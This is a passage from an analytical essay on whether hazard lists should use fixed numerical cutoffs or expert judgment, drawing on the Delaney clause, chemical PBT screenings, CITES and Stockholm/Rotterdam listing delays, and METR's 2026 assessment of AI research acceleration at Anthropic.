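| Higher cutoff | 8 | 9 | 17 | 89 | 169 |
| Original cutoff | 4 | 27 | 31 | 67 | 107 |
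| Lower cutoff | 2 | 54 | 56 | 74 | 94 |
| Judgment | 2 | 9 | 11 | 29 | 49 |

Each of the three cutoffs does best at one of the costs. Judgment beats all three, but only because the example assumes the committee is more accurate. The losses also leave out delay, which would count against the committee if hazards stayed in use while it deliberated.

Even the original cutoff is far better than having no criterion. Listing nothing would produce a loss of 200 units, and listing all 200 candidates would produce a loss of 180. Still, only 16 of the 43 chemicals it lists are hazardous, because harmless candidates outnumber hazardous ones nine to one. If a producer fairly complained that most listings were mistakes, the states could fairly reply that the criterion had reduced their losses by 113 units compared with listing every candidate.

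### The Delaney clause, a cutoff at zero

US food law contains a much blunter criterion. The Delaney clause, which Congress enacted for food additives in 1958 and for colours in 1960, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving an additive "found ... to induce cancer in man or animal", in the words of the colour provision, which a court opinion on Justia, a legal website, quotes. Its proxy for a risk to consumers is cancer in any animal, and the clause sets no minimum level of risk. (US colour law uses "listing" to mean approval, the reverse of a treaty schedule. In the terms used here, a ban under the clause is the equivalent of a listing.)

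The Delaney Clause is part of a broader standard that requires additives to be safe. The FDA has interpreted "safe" as a "reasonable certainty of no harm", and *Regulation*'s *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) points out that nobody has ever taken this to mean zero risk. The clause limits only the FDA's discretion to approve additives, so the FDA can still use the general standard to refuse one that damages the liver without causing cancer. Nearly all the clause's errors should therefore be false listings rather than missed hazards.

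In the 1980s the FDA tried to reduce those errors by reading an exception into the law. It approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in test animals. According to *Public Citizen v. Young*, Cane's summary of the case that followed, the agency estimated the cancer risk at one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. It treated any lifetime risk below one in a million as *de minimis*, or too small to fall under the law.

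If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had faced these risks, the orange dye would have caused about 0.01 cancers over their lifetimes and the red dye about 27, by a rough calculation. So the orange dye looks like a clear false listing. The red dye is less clear, since 27 cancers are a real harm to accept for the sake of a colour, although actual exposure would have been lower than the calculation assumes.

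Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington concluded "with some reluctance" that the clause had no exception for trivial risks. In January 1988 the losing side asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to a Department of Justice brief, but the ruling stood.

The FDA applied the clause again in January 2025, when it revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye in food and swallowed medicines. A 2022 petition had cited two studies in which male rats developed cancer after exposure to high levels of the dye. FDA (2025) announced the revocation "as a matter of law" and stated that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans. Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Authorizations to Be Revoked* (2025), a post on a law firm's blog, explains that the dye raises a thyroid hormone to which rats are much more sensitive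 than people. Studies in people had not shown that the dye changes thyroid hormone levels, and researchers had not found that it caused cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs.

By the FDA's own account, this was a false listing. The agency gave food companies two years, until January 15, 2027, to change their recipes, and gave drug makers until January 18, 2028.

The ban may still be defensible. If there is a 1% chance that the FDA is wrong about the mechanism and the dye does cause cancer in people, the formula supports a ban when a missed hazard would do more than 99 times as much harm as a false listing. That ratio could be reasonable for a dye, because its benefit is mostly appearance and many people eat it. But the Delaney clause would also ban a preservative that prevented food poisoning, where a false listing would do far more harm. The clause's main weakness may be that it ignores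 F, rather than that it is too cautious about cancer.

### Running cutoffs over whole inventories

The cases so far involve a few substances that attracted attention. Several research groups have applied cutoffs to whole inventories of chemicals, and their results show how much the outcome depends on the cutoff values and the data. Few of these chemicals have laboratory measurements for every property, so most groups used software that estimates half-life, bioaccumulation and toxicity from chemical structure.

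The best-known example is *Screening for PBT chemicals among the "existing" and "new" chemicals* by Strempel and colleagues (2012). They compared estimates of persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity (PBT) for about 95,000 chemicals with the REACH cutoffs and flagged around 3%. Among 2,781 chemicals from the EU's former list of "new chemicals", the share was 5%, so newer products had these properties too. Blepp and colleagues collected the results of this and other screenings, including one by Rorije and colleagues that added pesticides and medicines, one by Scheringer and colleagues that used the Stockholm Convention's cutoffs, and one by Öberg and Iqbal.

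| Screening | Chemicals screened | Cutoffs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strempel and colleagues | About 95,000 | REACH values for persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity | 2,889 (3.0%) |
| Strempel and colleagues | About 95,000 | Higher REACH values for persistence and bioaccumulation, with no toxicity test | 755 (0.8%) |
| Rorije and colleagues | 64,721 | The same higher values | 1,986 (3.1%) |
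| Scheringer and colleagues | 93,144 | Stockholm values for persistence, bioaccumulation and transport, with toxicity from REACH | 574 (0.6%) |
| Öberg and Iqbal | 48,782 | Their own measures of persistence and transport | 68 (0.1%) |

Between the two rows for Strempel and colleagues, the bioconcentration cutoff rises from 2,000 to 5,000, and the half-life cutoff for fresh water rises from 40 days to 60. The number of flagged chemicals falls by almost three-quarters, even though the second test also drops the toxicity criterion, which by itself could only have increased the number.

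More worryingly, Rorije and colleagues flagged about four times the share of chemicals that Strempel's second test did, using nominally the same cutoffs. The two groups used different inventories, which may explain part of the gap, and different estimates could explain the rest. Öberg and Iqbal flagged so few partly because they required a travel distance of more than 5,000 kilometres. Blepp and colleagues calculate that the Stockholm cutoff of two days in air corresponds to only about 690 kilometres in an average wind.

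Strempel and colleagues found that persistence data contributed most to the uncertainty in the number of PBT chemicals. With a fixed cutoff, a small error in these data can change a chemical's classification. If software estimates a half-life of 50 days in water for a chemical whose true half-life is 70, the chemical will wrongly fall below a two-month cutoff. Such errors are likely. *In Silico Screening-Level Prioritization of 8468 Chemicals Produced in OECD Countries* notes that EPI Suite, a widely used US government program, is known to underestimate the half-lives of persistent chemicals. Screening with it will therefore tend to miss hazards.

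None of these screenings measures how often the cutoffs are wrong, because nobody knows which of the 95,000 chemicals are hazardous. Blepp and colleagues warn that screening methods can produce many false positives. For example, if 1% of the 95,000 were hazardous and the cutoffs caught 80% of those, or 760, then 2,129 of the 2,889 flagged chemicals, about 74%, would be harmless. Most of the flagged chemicals would be harmless because hazards are rare, even though the cutoffs would clear almost all harmless chemicals.

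Organisations that look for chemicals to restrict seem to treat such lists as a starting point. In *Persistent, Bioaccumulative and Toxic chemicals*, ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, took 64 candidates from Strempel's list and 18 from elsewhere, then chose 18 of the 82 for detailed assessment. In *Identification of POP candidates for the Stockholm Convention*, Norway's environment agency, Miljødirektoratet, narrowed more than 10,000 plastic additives to nine for further investigation. The discarded chemicals were not necessarily safe, since both groups were looking for the strongest cases.

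*Application of Deep Learning to Predict the Persistence, Bioaccumulation, and Toxicity* describes a model trained to recognise PBT chemicals from 3,102 "validated" examples, but experts had verified only 317 of them. The other 2,785 were "potential" PBT chemicals from Strempel's screening, so a model trained on them will also learn the mistakes of the original cutoffs.

### Would a more detailed rule have done better?

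Kaplow argues that people who criticize rules as over- and under-inclusive usually compare a simple rule with a complex standard. But rules can be detailed too, like Diver's tables for pilots. On this view, the 38-unit gap between the cutoff and the committee in the 200-candidate example reflects how crude that particular cutoff is, and a more detailed cutoff might close the gap.

The reply is correct as logic. How much it helps in practice depends on whether anybody could have written the better rule in time.

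Congress could have exempted additives with an estimated lifetime cancer risk below one in a million, a threshold the FDA was already using. Both dyes in *Public Citizen v. Young* would have qualified. This rule would still have relied on a proxy, since estimated risk depends on how scientists extrapolate from animals to people, but it would have prevented the obvious mistake of banning Orange No. 17.

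Congress had already made the clause more complex for farm animals. The *DES proviso*, named after a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to livestock, allows cancer-causing drugs and feed additives if approved tests find no residue in the food. The Medical and Public Health Law Site reproduces a government legal opinion about how the FDA applied it. Unlike the basic clause, the proviso separates what the animal eats from what people eat. Whether a drug or additive is allowed also depends on the test used, because a more sensitive method can detect residue that an older one missed.

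Red No. 3 is a harder case. A rule could exempt cancers whose mechanism "does not occur in humans", but somebody would have to judge that for each substance, so the rule would in effect be a standard. A rule that exempted rat cancers caused by this particular hormone would be precise, but lawmakers could have included it in 1960 only if they had already known about the mechanism. Otherwise, they would have had to add it after scientists worked the mechanism out.

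They could have required cancer in two species instead. That rule needed no knowledge of hormones, and Red No. 3 would have passed on the evidence that Daily Intake describes. But the rule would also have missed hazards, because a substance that causes cancer in people might do so in only one of the species that laboratories test. The added detail would have reduced false alarms only by increasing missed hazards, which is the same trade-off as before.

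Among the chemicals, D4 best supports Kaplow's reply. Breivik, McLachlan and Wania (2023), in *Added value of the emissions fractions approach*, tested a more complex measure on 12,615 chemicals. It estimates the share of a chemical's emissions that accumulates in the soil and water of remote regions, combining transport, deposition and persistence in one number. The measure is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because anyone with the model and the data can work out the answer beforehand. Since it counts only what reaches remote soil and water, it addresses the reason D4 looks like a false positive.

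The more complex measure, however, flagged more chemicals than the existing method, which combines how far a chemical travels with how long it lasts overall. It flagged 2,980 chemicals (23.6%), compared with 1,205 (9.6%). Some chemicals accumulate in remote regions without meeting the cutoff for overall persistence, so the existing method does not flag them. The existing method also considers travel through air and through water separately, and 242 chemicals exceed the transport cutoff only when the model combines the two. Breivik and colleagues warn that simple half-life criteria at the Annex D stage may screen out many chemicals that could do harm. But nobody has checked these disagreements between models against observed damage. Breivik and colleagues also set each threshold at the lowest value among 14 long-recognised pollutants, so even the complex rule is based on past cases.

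That is a serious limitation for a chemical like PFOS. A detailed rule could have included a cutoff for accumulation in air-breathing animals, and another for a chemical's tendency to move from air into fat, as endosulfan does. Both are easy to name now, but the drafters in the 1990s would have had to anticipate chemicals unlike the ones they knew best.

Even that rule would probably have missed PFOA, a close relative of PFOS. Some studies show that it builds up along food chains and others do not, and drinking water can be people's main source of exposure. McLachlan concludes that regulators would have to waive the bioaccumulation criterion for chemicals like this, since a chemical can do harm without accumulating. The German environment agency has proposed different criteria for protecting water, which replace bioaccumulation with mobility. Putting those into Annex D would require every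 member state to agree. The review committee could instead use the open wording already there, and states listed PFOA in 2019.

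## How weight-of-evidence judgments vary and how long they take

In the example with 200 candidates, the committee did better than the cutoff because its judgments were more accurate and took no time. Real committees may be less accurate and slower. Experts who read the same study often disagree about whether to trust it, and listings that depend on judgment can take years.

### Five steps, with discretion at each

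A weight-of-evidence assessment has roughly five steps. Assessors gather the studies, rate each one, combine the results, state how confident they are and make a decision.

The Stockholm Convention's review committee went through these steps for brominated dioxins in 2025 and got stuck. These chemicals form by accident in processes such as waste burning and the production of some flame retardants. They are close relatives of the chlorinated dioxins on the treaty's original list. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) describes the arguments.

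When a committee gathers studies, somebody has to decide which ones count. The Indian member quoted several papers on how little researchers know about these chemicals. The papers were not in the draft risk profile, and the chair ruled that the committee could not discuss research its members had not reviewed. The ruling was fair to the other members, but it meant that the evidence the committee considered depended partly on who had submitted what in time.

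Assessors then rate each study for reliability, meaning the quality of the work and its write-up, and for relevance, meaning how well it fits the question. About 4,200 brominated and mixed dioxins are possible in theory, and many have no data. The drafters filled the gaps with read-across, inferring the toxicity of an untested chemical from that of a similar, tested one. An Austrian observer accepted read-across because both families of dioxin act on the same receptor. The Chinese member thought it could introduce uncertainty, and a Russian observer rejected modelling as a substitute for experiments.

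No formula combines the rated studies into an answer. The drafter was sure that dioxins with four to eight bromine or chlorine atoms are persistent, less sure about those with two or three, and doubtful about those with one. The committee could treat the whole family as one group or, as an American observer suggested, narrow it to the members with better evidence. That choice would change which chemicals are listed even if everyone agreed about every study.

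The drafter expressed his confidence in words, describing the middle group as likely to meet the criterion but "with a lower level of confidence". Such wording is hard to use in a decision because it may not show whether the chance of hazard is high enough to justify listing.

At the last step, members had to decide how much uncertainty they could accept. Under Article 8 of the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty cannot block a proposal, and many members wanted to go ahead. But the members from China, India and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing, and the committee put off the decision. It had settled a similar disagreement over endosulfan years earlier by majority vote, so it also has discretion over whether to vote or wait.

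### Eight studies and 75 assessors

Rating is the easiest step to test, because researchers can give the same study to many assessors and compare their answers, which is called a ring test. *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)* (Kase, Korkaric and colleagues, 2016) reports a ring test with 75 assessors from 12 countries, who worked for regulators, consultancies, and chemical and drug companies. Most had more than five years of experience.

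The test compared two rating methods. The Klimisch method, which dates from 1997 and underlies many regulatory procedures, sorts studies into four categories: reliable without restrictions, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable (when the write-up leaves out too much). Regulators generally use studies in the first two categories and treat the rest as supporting information at most. CRED, the newer method, uses the same categories but adds a long checklist with guidance on each item.

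Kase and colleagues chose eight studies of how chemicals affect fish, algae and other aquatic life. In late 2012, 62 assessors each received two of the studies to rate with the Klimisch method. In spring 2013, 54 assessors, most of them from the first round, each received two to rate with a draft of CRED. No assessor rated the same study twice.

| Result | Klimisch | CRED (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings collected | 121 | 104 |
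| Ratings of "reliable", with or without restrictions | 53% | 26% |
| Average consistency on reliability | 45% | 56% |
| Average consistency on relevance | 36% | 43% |
| Responses "confident" or "very confident" about reliability | 60% | 80% |

The consistency score is the share of ratings in the most common category minus the average share of the other two, excluding ratings of "not assignable". It is 100% if everyone agrees and zero if the ratings are spread evenly. A score of 45% means about 63% of the assessors who reached a conclusion chose the most common category, and a score of 56% means about 71% did. With the Klimisch method, two assessors picked at random would therefore have agreed only about half the time.

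Some of the disagreements would have decided whether a regulator could use the study at all. For three of the eight studies, 57%, 45% and 40% of the Klimisch ratings made the study usable. If a listing depended on the first of these, a single assessor's decision would be close to a coin toss. A committee would be more predictable, since a majority of 31 independent assessors, the size of the Stockholm committee, would accept that study about 78% of the time. But real committee members discuss the evidence, and governments nominate them, so their votes are not independent.

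The CRED checklist helped assessors notice problems. In one study, researchers exposed algae to more insecticide than can dissolve in water. Only one of the 17 assessors using the Klimisch method mentioned this, and that person still rated the study usable. With CRED, nearly everyone who called the study unreliable gave the excess concentration as a reason.

Assessors using the Klimisch method also rated a company's laboratory report as more reliable than a journal article about the same experiment, apparently because the report followed an official quality standard called Good Laboratory Practice. None of them called the report unreliable, whereas 63% of those using CRED did.

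These results probably overstate how much assessors disagree about ordinary studies, because Kase and colleagues chose studies they expected to fall near the line between usable and unusable. They had also developed CRED. The improvement in consistency was only a trend, and for three of the eight studies consistency on reliability went down. Greater agreement also doesn't prove that the assessments were more accurate, since assessors can all make the same mistake.

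The drop in the share of usable ratings, from 53% to 26%, may matter more than the change in consistency. A regulator that switched methods could lose half its evidence on studies like these, even though no new research had been done. It could then miss hazards, if the discarded studies were the ones that found harm, or it could avoid false listings.

Ratings still depended on judgment even with more detailed guidance. The draft marked some CRED criteria as critical, but the assessors refused to use the label because a flaw that ruins one experiment may be harmless in another. One study was rated "not reliable" even though it met 90% of the criteria, while another that met 47% was rated "reliable with restrictions".

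### Species that wait for protection

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) restricts trade in about 39,000 kinds of animals and plants. Its member states decide what to list at conferences every three years. A separate body, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), publishes the Red List, which rates species by their risk of extinction and records what threatens them. The time between a species' Red List rating and its CITES listing gives a measure of delay.

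*Long delays in banning trade in threatened species* (2019), by Frank and David Wilcove, measures how long CITES took to protect 958 species that the Red List identified as threatened by international trade. According to UChicago News' *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process*, 28% had no CITES protection. In all, 62% had either waited as long as 19 years for protection or were still waiting, some of them 24 years after the Red List first identified them. The most threatened species waited just as long as the others.

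Another 36% had received CITES protection before the Red List identified them, according to European Scientist's *Delays in wildlife trade bans are placing hundreds of species at risk*. A rule that made a Red List entry necessary and sufficient for CITES listing would have helped the species that waited, but it would have delayed protection for the roughly 345 species that CITES protected first.

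Probably little of the wait was for evidence, because Frank and Wilcove start counting when scientists have already identified the threat. Governments still need trade data for a proposal, but the process also gives them plenty of chances to do nothing. Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*, explain that only member states can make proposals and that they do so unsystematically. Adoption depends on the evidence and on whether the species is famous and has governments or campaign groups behind it. Princeton SPIA's *Research Briefs February 13, 2019* (2019) reports that Frank and Wilcove wanted states to vote promptly on every species listed as threatened by trade on the Red List. That would shorten the wait for a proposal, but states could still vote against listing.

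In a more recent count, Challender and colleagues found 2,211 species likely to be threatened by international trade, of which 904 (41%) were not in CITES. We can't conclude that delays have grown since 2019, because they selected species differently and did not measure how long any had waited. Their method can run automatically, with results comparable to sorting the species by hand, which is another reason to doubt that a shortage of assessors explains the backlog.

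A gap between the two lists is not always a failure. *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* cautions against expecting them to match, because CITES is mainly a trade agreement. Challender and colleagues add that a trade ban can harm a species, for example by removing a reason to conserve it. Some of the 904 species may be better off unlisted, though probably not most of them.

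### The Stockholm listings of 2025

In 2025 the Stockholm conference added three entries to Annex A: the insecticide chlorpyrifos, a group of industrial chemicals called medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, and the long-chain relatives of PFOA. The review committee had agreed in January 2022 that all three met the screening criteria, and it recommended listing them 32 months later, in September 2024. The full process, from nomination to listing, took longer, because states had nominated the chemicals before the January 2022 meeting and the conference did not list them until 2025.

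The three reached the recommendation together, but each had been delayed a year, for different reasons. In September 2022 the committee adopted risk profiles for the paraffins and the PFOA relatives, but it held back the chlorpyrifos profile until October 2023 because some members questioned how severe the chemical's effects were. By then it had evaluated control measures for the other two. They were delayed mostly by questions about the scope of the ban, because the committee wanted more work on exemptions for the PFOA relatives and on exactly which chemicals the paraffin entry would cover.

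Those questions are partly political, since an exemption protects somebody's business, but whether a safe substitute exists is a question of fact. Some of the delay also comes from the committee meeting only about once a year. A question that experts could answer in a month can therefore hold up a chemical for a year.

Other chemicals have taken much longer. The committee decided in 2006 to draft a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins and did not recommend listing them until 2016.

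The conference rarely obstructs the committee's recommendations, and by late 2025 it had listed all 22 pollutants that the committee had recommended. Politics mostly affected the terms of the listings. In 2025 states added exemptions that the committee had not recommended, and IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, complained that governments wanted many of them "just in case". The Finnish member observed that some countries had examined their own uses of the chemicals only after the committee's recommendation. A faster committee might therefore get a ban sooner but with more exemptions.

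The Stockholm figures start with the committee's first review, while Frank and Wilcove measure CITES delays from the scientific finding, so the two are not directly comparable. Many Stockholm listings would look much slower if measured from the first good evidence of harm.

### What delay does to the example

In the example, each unlisted hazard does 1 unit of harm a year for ten years. The committee catches 18 of the 20 hazards, so each year it takes to decide adds 18 units of harm. A two-year delay raises its total loss from 29 to 65, just below the cutoff's 67, and a three-year delay raises it to 83. The two losses are equal at a delay of about 2.1 years.

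The answer also depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If a missed hazard does 20 units of harm instead of 10, it could do 2 units a year for 10 years or 1 unit a year for 20 years. A year's delay would allow twice as much harm in the first case.

| Committee's delay | 1 unit a year for 10 years | 2 units a year for 10 years | 1 unit a year for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 49 | 49 |
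| One year | 47 | 85 | 67 |
| Two years | 65 | 121 | 85 |
| Three years | 83 | 157 | 103 |
| Cutoff, with no delay | 67 | 107 | 107 |

If the harm comes fast, the committee has to finish within about a year and seven months to beat the cutoff. If it is spread over 20 years, the committee has more than three years. Persistent pollutants are closer to the second case because they go on doing harm for decades, which gives the Stockholm committee some excuse for being slow. (The excuse is weaker if each year's emissions add to a stock that nobody can clean up.)

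This comparison should count only the extra time that judgment takes. With a pure cutoff, the Stockholm Convention would still need nominations, laboratory data and a vote of the conference. If the 32 months between screening and recommendation were all extra, the committee's loss in the first column would be 77, or 10 more than the cutoff's. If a cutoff would have needed eight of those months anyway, the extra delay would be two years and the committee's loss would be slightly smaller than the cutoff's.

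### Judging an AI company from the inside

Assessors can judge an AI capability from test results, the opinions of people who work with the models, and a company's internal records. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used all three in 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI's ability to speed up AI research matters partly because it could bring other dangerous capabilities sooner.

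According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

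Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The choice of method could therefore change the conclusion from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, much as the choice between Klimisch and CRED changed how many studies were usable.

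METR also had to decide how much weight to give each source. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that their best internal model made them work about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. That seems right, since people are poor judges of their own productivity, and faster staff may still have to wait for a training run to finish. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that AI had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, but noted that colleagues disagreed.

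In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), went further and thought that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

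A numerical cutoff still requires judgment if nobody can measure the quantity precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A treaty listing any AI system that doubled the speed of AI research would appear to contain a rule, but its committee would have to use judgment, as METR did, to decide whether a system met it.

Outsiders can't repeat METR's weighing of the evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern may be genuine, but nobody could run a ring test on this assessment without giving a second team the same access. In an earlier case, more of the evidence was available to criticise. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had drawn too much from a small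 staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model.

### When the tests stop working

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It stops being informative when models can do nearly everything in the test set, and even before that, results become more sensitive to how researchers analyse them. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, its time horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

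METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but people have to grade some of these. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human grading brings back the problem that Kase and colleagues measured, because two graders may disagree about what is useful. AI assessors also have less shared guidance than toxicologists, who can refer to internationally agreed test guidelines. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, see no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of advanced AI.

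METR was much faster than any treaty committee, but AI capabilities could still have changed considerably during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. The original time-horizon data showed task length doubling about every four months. At that rate, the length of the tasks that models could complete would have grown by more than half in those eleven weeks, and would have doubled eight times over the 32 months that the Stockholm committee spent on chlorpyrifos. A chemical's half-life does not change during a review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change.

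### Evidence that no cutoff foresaw

The best argument for accepting this variation and delay is that a committee can use evidence that nobody had in mind when writing the criteria. One example is UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. In January 2021 the Stockholm committee agreed that it met the screening criteria, although members were still asking whether seabirds and plastic debris in the ocean could carry it to remote regions. A year later they agreed that it warranted global action. The treaty's only numerical cutoff for long-range transport is a half-life in air, which doesn't cover transport by seabirds or debris. The open wording beside that cutoff let the committee consider both, and UV-328 is now on the list.

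Judgment also helped METR. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so a criterion that tracked only training compute would have missed it. Public data would not have been enough either because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone looking only at released models could still argue that capability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models made that much harder to believe. Brinsa thinks some of the most useful evidence was the dates when those models became available to most of Anthropic's staff, and it is hard to imagine anyone including such dates in a listing criterion beforehand.

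## Who gains from precise and from open criteria

The open wording that helped the Stockholm committee with UV-328 also gives governments and companies more room to argue for the result they want. A state may therefore prefer a fixed cutoff or case-by-case judgment depending on whose products it expects the criterion to cover.

### Rules for others, standards for oneself

Most domestic law binds people other than those who write it, but Bodansky points out that states both write treaties and have to obey them. Often they also interpret them, because many treaties have no court to overrule a government's reading of its duties. A state will prefer a rule when it is thinking about other states' conduct, since a rule leaves them few excuses, but will prefer a standard for its own conduct so that it can interpret it to suit itself. In the published version, *Rules vs. Standards in International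 Environmental Law* (2004), Bodansky adds that a state that mainly wants to keep its freedom of action may even prefer a less effective norm.

With chemicals, these two concerns often belong to different states. Suppose that three countries make a pesticide and 150 do not. The 150 would lose very little from a listing, so they would be happy with a cutoff that the pesticide clearly exceeds. The three producers would rather have a criterion like "sufficiently persistent", which lets them dispute each study. States may be more even-handed when they first negotiate the criteria, because nobody knows who will make the next pesticide. Negotiators of an AI list would be less uncertain about this, since they already know which few countries have the leading developers.

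Vague wording is also easier to agree on, which matters most when a treaty needs consensus. Bodansky gives the example of the UN climate treaty, which aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. A limit of 450 or 550 parts per million of greenhouse gases would have given later negotiators more guidance, but governments could not agree on a figure and scientists did not know enough to justify one. A precise rule can also win consensus if it is weak enough, as Bodansky thinks happened with an early European agreement to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. In a treaty with a schedule of listed chemicals, vague criteria only postpone the disagreement until somebody nominates a chemical.

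Bodansky thinks rules are essential when each state will act only if the others do. A government won't scrap its weapons if its rivals have only promised to do something reasonable. For chemicals, this is mostly an argument for a definite list. A state that closes a factory wants to know that its competitors must close theirs, and an entry in Annex A sets out what they all must do, even if the committee judged the evidence loosely. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an arms control treaty whose central ban is a standard, but the declarations and inspections that let states check on each other rely on its schedules.

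Distrust of whoever will apply the law is another reason to write rules. In the climate negotiations that followed the Kyoto Protocol, the United States wanted a strong compliance system but proposed automatic consequences, so that the new compliance committee would have no discretion. States that distrust a listing committee can instead keep the final decision for themselves. The members of the Stockholm Convention do this through their conference, which may help explain why they tolerate open criteria. They would probably want more numerical cutoffs if a committee could list chemicals on its own authority. The link between distrust and rules is only a tendency. Bodansky admits that human rights and trade law don't fit it well, because outside tribunals apply broad standards there, and he tentatively suggests that states trust those tribunals more.

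### What one objection can do

How much protection the final decision gives a state depends on how the conference votes. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, importing countries must give their informed consent before a chemical listed in Annex III enters, but listing does not ban the chemical. A committee of 31 government-designated experts recommends chemicals, and the conference then decides by consensus. A single member state can therefore block a listing, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. Adopted listings apply to all member states, including the listing of the pesticide carbosulfan, which took effect on 22 October 2025.

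The committee first recommended chrysotile, or white asbestos, in 2006. In 2011, Insurance Journal (2011) reported, Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected and the proposal failed. At a later conference the objectors were Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria. Canada was no longer among them, but that made no difference. In 2025 chrysotile was one of ten candidates that, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/860* (2025), met all the relevant criteria. The conference listed two of the ten, carbosulfan and a formulation of another pesticide, fenthion. (BRS Conventions' *Making Visible the Invisible*, the secretariat's press release, called this important progress.)

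Consensus is hard to reach even when each state is unlikely to object. Suppose a treaty has 150 members, each with an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given chemical. The probability that all 150 accept it is 0.99^150, or about 22%. If vague criteria make objecting easier and raise each state's chance to 2%, the probability falls to about 5%. Under a three-fourths majority, 38 states would have to vote against the chemical to stop it, which would almost never happen in either case. Real objections aren't independent, because they come mostly from states that make or use the chemical. But a chemical with any commercial value is likely to have at least one such state defending it.

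Decisions on the insecticide chlorpyrifos allow a rough comparison of two voting rules. The Stockholm conference listed it in May 2025, but days later the Rotterdam conference could not agree even to share information about it during trade, according to IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that dozens of countries supported the Rotterdam listing, while Russia, Belarus, India and Ecuador were among those opposed. Opponents wanted experts to consider the matter, and some said they lacked alternatives. Sri Lanka spoke in favour of voting on scientific questions.

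Unlike the Rotterdam conference, the Stockholm conference can fall back on a majority vote and let states opt out. A state that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain for exemptions, and the chlorpyrifos listing contains many of them. The comparison doesn't prove that the voting rule caused the different outcomes, because the two treaties have different members and the offer of exemptions might have won over reluctant states without any threat of a vote. An opt-out can also weaken a listing, since the state that uses it may be the one that makes most of the chemical.

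A numerical criterion would probably not have gotten chrysotile listed. The committee had already found that it qualified, and its opponents blocked it anyway. A number would have made it harder for them to ask for more expert study, but they could still have blocked the listing. The veto comes from the voting rule, and an open criterion mainly gives a state a more respectable reason for using it. A cutoff would remove the veto only if every chemical above it were listed automatically, and a state that expected to use its veto would have little reason to agree to that.

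### Glyphosate and the choice of evidence

Bodansky also mentions a familiar argument that rules limit favouritism, because an official who must apply a fixed number can't bend it for a friend. Under an open criterion, a company can try to influence which studies the assessors read and how much weight each one gets. The dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, shows how this can work.

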